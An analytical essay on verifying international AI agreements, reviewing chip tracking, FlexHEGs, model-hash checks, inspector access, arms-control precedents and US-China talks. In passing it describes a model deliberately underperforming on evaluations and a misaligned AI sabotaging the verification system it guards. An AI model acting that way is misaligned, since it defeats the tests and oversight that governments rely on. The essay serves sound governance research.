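A deeper problem is that training can consist largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones. Developers also use models to write synthetic data for training other models. Capped pods could do most of this work, because only text has to leave them, and a smaller cluster could update the weights. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the cap would not stop developers from generating synthetic data. Signatures may not help either, because Scher and Thiergart expect a model answering questions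 about sport to look much like the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. A model producing training data would presumably look much like one serving customers.

These methods weaken the link between the size of a pre-training run and how dangerous the resulting model is. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that shifting compute from pre-training to running models could undermine rules based on training thresholds. A limit on pre-training would still make it harder to build a larger base model. Baker and colleagues point out more generally that proving compliance with a technical rule does not prove that the rule reduces the danger.

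*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that auditors verify how companies divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers. Lifland argues that if governments only delay training runs, better algorithms will accumulate in the meantime and cause a sudden jump in ability when training resumes. Auditors would need to know the purpose of each job, which they cannot learn from power readings.

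### Testing the right model

Evaluations depend less on training size, provided that the developer submits the model it actually uses. To check this, Scher and Thiergart propose running the model in a trusted execution environment during the test and in deployment. Each time, the environment computes a hash of the weights and code, and the chip signs it with its private key. If the two hashes match, an inspector can tell that the tested model is the deployed one without seeing the weights or code. Re-running the last part of training can link the same hash to a declared training run.

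The report rates this method as Medium and estimates that it needs one to four years of development. In 2024 NVIDIA's version worked only on single H100s, but Llama 3.1 405B at 16-bit precision does not fit on even eight. NVIDIA had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks, and a state that extracted the key could sign a false hash. Exact matching would also fail if developers adjusted a model between testing and release, as they often do. A secure record of every change could show how much the released version differed from the tested one. Another option is to examine the model's outputs. MATS, a research training programme, lists a technique called Token-DiFR that can detect almost perfectly, from only 300 tokens, whether a model's weights have been compressed to 4 bits.

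Even if the hashes match, a state could be running a second, more capable model on other chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies look for signs of such a model in the economy or the armed forces, but note that the state could use it for AI research or cyber operations without leaving such signs.

An authentic test can also miss dangerous abilities. Evaluators may lack the time or access to bring out a model's best performance, and someone may later discover a technique that does. Fixed questions are often not enough, so evaluators may need to fine-tune the model or examine its internals, which exposes more of the developer's secrets. A developer could train a model to underperform deliberately, or the model could do so without the developer intending it. Scher and Thiergart say it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out everything a sufficiently advanced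 model can do. Risks that arise only when a model interacts with the world are very hard to evaluate before release.

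## Whether states would grant the access in time

Scher and Thiergart would give inspectors more access where verification technology is unfinished. This works well for declared chips, since cameras and guarded exits can do most of what a chip that reports its own location would do. It works less well for code and models, and it gives a rival government a close view of some of a country's most valuable secrets.

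### What access can replace

The times below are Scher and Thiergart's estimates for designing and implementing each method.

| What inspectors check | Technical method | Substitute | What the substitute exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips stay where they are | Chips that report their location: 2–4 years | Cameras and monitored entrances: under 2 years for the entrances | The site's layout and equipment, and the movement of chips |
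| Chips do only permitted work | FlexHEG: 1–3 years for existing chips, 2–5 for new ones | Inspectors who read the code: 1–2 years | Model designs and training methods, perhaps weights |
| The developer submits the right model for testing | Matching hashes from trusted execution environments: 1–4 years | Evaluators who watch the tests on site | The model's abilities, and the evaluators' own questions |

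An inspector learns far more from reading the code than from the single answer a FlexHEG could be programmed to give, but with less assurance, because the code shown may not be what is running on the chips.

On-site evaluation has a similar gap, because watching a test does not prove that the developer uses the same model elsewhere. Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, since a developer who learns them can train a model to pass. So access replaces the technology almost fully for declared chips, but only partly for code and evaluations.

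Governments could also switch chips off. Inspectors could confirm this by checking the power supply, or by seeing the chips stacked on a table instead of in server racks. Scher and Thiergart think this would take less than a year to arrange, and it would reveal almost nothing. But it would also stop any useful work the chips were doing, so they suggest it only for emergencies and transitions.

### What the missile treaties show

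Scher and Thiergart cite START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, as the precedent for monitored entrances. START took the idea from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one at Magna, Utah. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk until START expired in 2009.

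American inspectors had to tell similar missiles apart, which was harder than counting them. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 had an identical first stage, but the treaty banned only the SS-20, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. The inspectors therefore X-rayed the second stage through the missile's canister, which let them identify the missile without learning how the factory built it.

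Monitoring at the Votkinsk missile plant is a good precedent for putting fences and cameras around a data centre, because chips, like missiles, have to leave through a gate. Letting inspectors read code is closer to handing over a missile's blueprints, so Votkinsk is a poor precedent for that.

The INF Treaty also shows that governments can change their minds quickly. Soviet leaders had resisted on-site inspection for decades, but accepted it within about two years of Mikhail Gorbachev taking power in 1985. In 1987 the Reagan administration proposed short-notice inspections of suspected sites almost anywhere, then retreated when Moscow showed signs of agreeing, because American agencies and companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their facilities.

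Scher and Thiergart write that effective verification tools could be a "catalyst" for agreements, and cite a 2017 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study of the INF Treaty. The history of nuclear test bans supports a weaker claim. In *Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 article, Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, explains that an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work gave negotiators something to build on when they were ready. But the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

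*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) concludes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, although technology has also set limits. Good tools can remove one reason for refusing an agreement, but governments may have others.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain one of those other reasons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement needs enough transparency for each side to tell whether the other is complying, but too much would let inspectors learn enough to threaten a side's security. If compliance can't be checked without exceeding that limit, no inspection regime will satisfy both sides, even if both would gain from having fewer weapons.

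Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the Cold War, the rivalries of the interwar years, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had reason to suspect inspectors. In the 1990s, American intelligence services used the United Nations inspection teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, as the American press revealed in 1999.

The gap between minimum and maximum access depends partly on the technology. Daley describes a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos and biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from a distance, so inspectors need little access. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain many unrelated commercial secrets. AI data centres fall in between. They are big and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists, intelligence agencies and armed forces.

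Scher and Thiergart do not cite Coe and Vaynman, but they offer three ways to reduce the problem.

The first measure is to keep AI data centres away from military sites and from other computing, which Scher and Thiergart think would take one to two years. Inspectors could then enter a data centre without seeing a military base. Separation would not protect a model that the armed forces also use, because its weights would still be in the building.

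Scher and Thiergart would also limit what information inspectors can take home. Inspectors could live on site, with restricted contact with their own country, until what they had learned was out of date. Scher and Thiergart think the information might take months or a couple of years to go out of date if AI is advancing quickly. However, an agreement that slowed AI development would keep it valuable for longer.

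The third is the jointly trusted data centre that Scher and Thiergart propose for re-running work, perhaps in a neutral country. They estimate it would take one to six years to set up. The best protection for secrets could therefore take as long as the technology that granting access was meant to replace.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley begins with the test-ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered three. Both figures were judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

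Daley draws three warnings from arms control. First, access that proves compliance also exposes secrets, as Coe and Vaynman argued. Second, better analysis makes even limited data more revealing. Regular reports of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and future AI may extract more from the same records. Third, how much verification is enough is a political decision rather than a technical one.

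These problems can reinforce one another. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

To slow this cycle, Daley wants "filterable" monitoring, which would separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what information left the site. Daley says it is conjecture whether this can work against a state. A FlexHEG is an attempt at such a filter, but an inspector who has read code cannot forget it, so the argument is strongest against the premise that access can replace technology.

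Governments could also demand less certainty from verification. Panda and McKeon advise AI researchers to avoid planning around the worst case. Scher and Thiergart assume a state-level cheater, which is a reasonable test for finding weaknesses. But verification would require far more access if governments refused to sign a treaty unless it could catch such a cheater.

Whether governments would want an agreement depends on what they expect from winning the AI race. Daley assumes that both countries want warning of each other's progress, but notes that the leading country would have little reason to give that warning if it expected a lasting advantage. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Their companion essay, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*,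 adds that limits on frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. The case for restraint is strongest if governments believe that the winner might lose control of its own AI. If they expect the winner to stay in control and dominate the loser, the leading country may well refuse inspections.

### How long the preparation takes

Scher and Thiergart list six kinds of work that must start well before an agreement:

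- FlexHEGs;
- a data centre and computing equipment that both sides trust;
- gathering and tracking existing chips;
- gathering and tracking the chip supply chain;
- chips that can run models but are of little use for training them;
- security strong enough to keep model weights in a few known buildings.

The last may be the only way to monitor inference, because inspectors would need to know of every copy of a model.

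The estimates imply that if governments had made this work a priority in December 2026, FlexHEGs fitted to existing chips would be ready between late 2027 and late 2029. New chips with the same protection would follow between late 2028 and late 2031, and a trusted data centre between late 2027 and late 2032. Chips that can only run models would need at least two years of development, then more time for mass production.

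AI may change faster than that. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. On either date, only the fastest versions of the retrofitted FlexHEG and the trusted data centre would be ready, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on cameras, chip counts, limits on data connections and reading code.

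These forecasts may be too early. Automated research would not defeat inspection immediately, but it would speed up the decline in the number of chips a secret project needs.

Governments have also been slow with the easier steps. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart suggested tracking the resale of H100s throughout 2025 and making large computing providers report where their AI data centres were. They thought President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI might already require the reports. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act in mid-November 2026. Neither the tracking nor the reporting needs foreign inspectors or China's consent. If one government takes this long to track its own exports, two rivals would open their data centres in time only after a large change in political mood, which Scher and Thiergart assume.

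### When the cheater has advanced AI

Scher and Thiergart write that once AI matches human experts, a top-priority state operation might be closer to 100,000 AI systems working at or near that level than to 1,000 people. If governments used AI to guard the verification system, and that AI was misaligned, meaning it had goals its makers did not intend, it might sabotage the system.

AI could help inspectors too. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two countries jointly build an "evaluations bot", which would examine a secret model and report only the result. They estimate that AI capable of such confidential work will take one to four years. Both sides would need to trust the bot, and neither should be able to trick it into revealing more. Software like this could improve along with AI, but security features inside chips are slow to replace. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a world with superintelligent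 AI would need new mechanisms, and that trying to design them now is probably futile.

Scher and Thiergart also warned that advanced AI might break cryptography that people now trust. On 5 December 2026, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms but said that the newer American post-quantum standards were not affected.

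Location checks and model hashes both depend on chips signing their messages. If the signature method were weak, a cheater might forge those messages without opening the chip. The announcement does not show that any particular chip has this weakness, and new chips could use the newer standards. But it makes such forgery more plausible, and it strengthens the case for methods that depend less on cryptography, such as counting chips by hand.

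### Who has taken up the argument

The closest successors to the 2024 report share an author with it. Scher is the first author of MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The coalition would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. In the draft, verification is a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other.

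Scher also co-wrote a July 2025 study with 26 others for Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) found that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances in technology, some of them with existing hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues expect verification for AI in data centres to be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would combine simple, purpose-built monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked. They are less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

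The Oxford result strengthens the case because Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic technical and political assumptions, while Scher and Thiergart call their own "very optimistic". But it is not independent confirmation, because Scher worked on both, and Scher and Thiergart thanked Ben Harack for discussion or feedback and cited the Oxford study before it came out. They did the same with Mauricio Baker and the RAND paper on six layers of verification. Much of the agreement in this field comes from a small group of people who read one another's drafts.

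Interest has spread beyond that group. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has issued a brief on verifying frontier AI. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study by Chinese and Western researchers, none of whom co-wrote the 2024 report or is acknowledged in it. The study describes three complementary approaches, built on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements both countries can accept will require more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. This conclusion is more cautious than "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon". But the study shows that researchers from both countries can discuss the problem together, which any joint work on trusted hardware would require.

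In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have started to talk about AI safety. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The leaders discussed AI again during Xi's three-day visit to the White House in September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #82* (2026). Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States then announced the dialogue,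 along with a channel for AI incidents. Scher and Thiergart had recommended shared incident reporting to build trust without revealing much.

In November the leaders met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

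In July, Sheehan (2026) had recommended a deliberately modest approach, "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. The talks so far are closer to that approach than to the sense of emergency that Scher and Thiergart assume. An incident channel lets each government choose what to tell the other, whereas a chip count or a code inspection would require each to let the other check.
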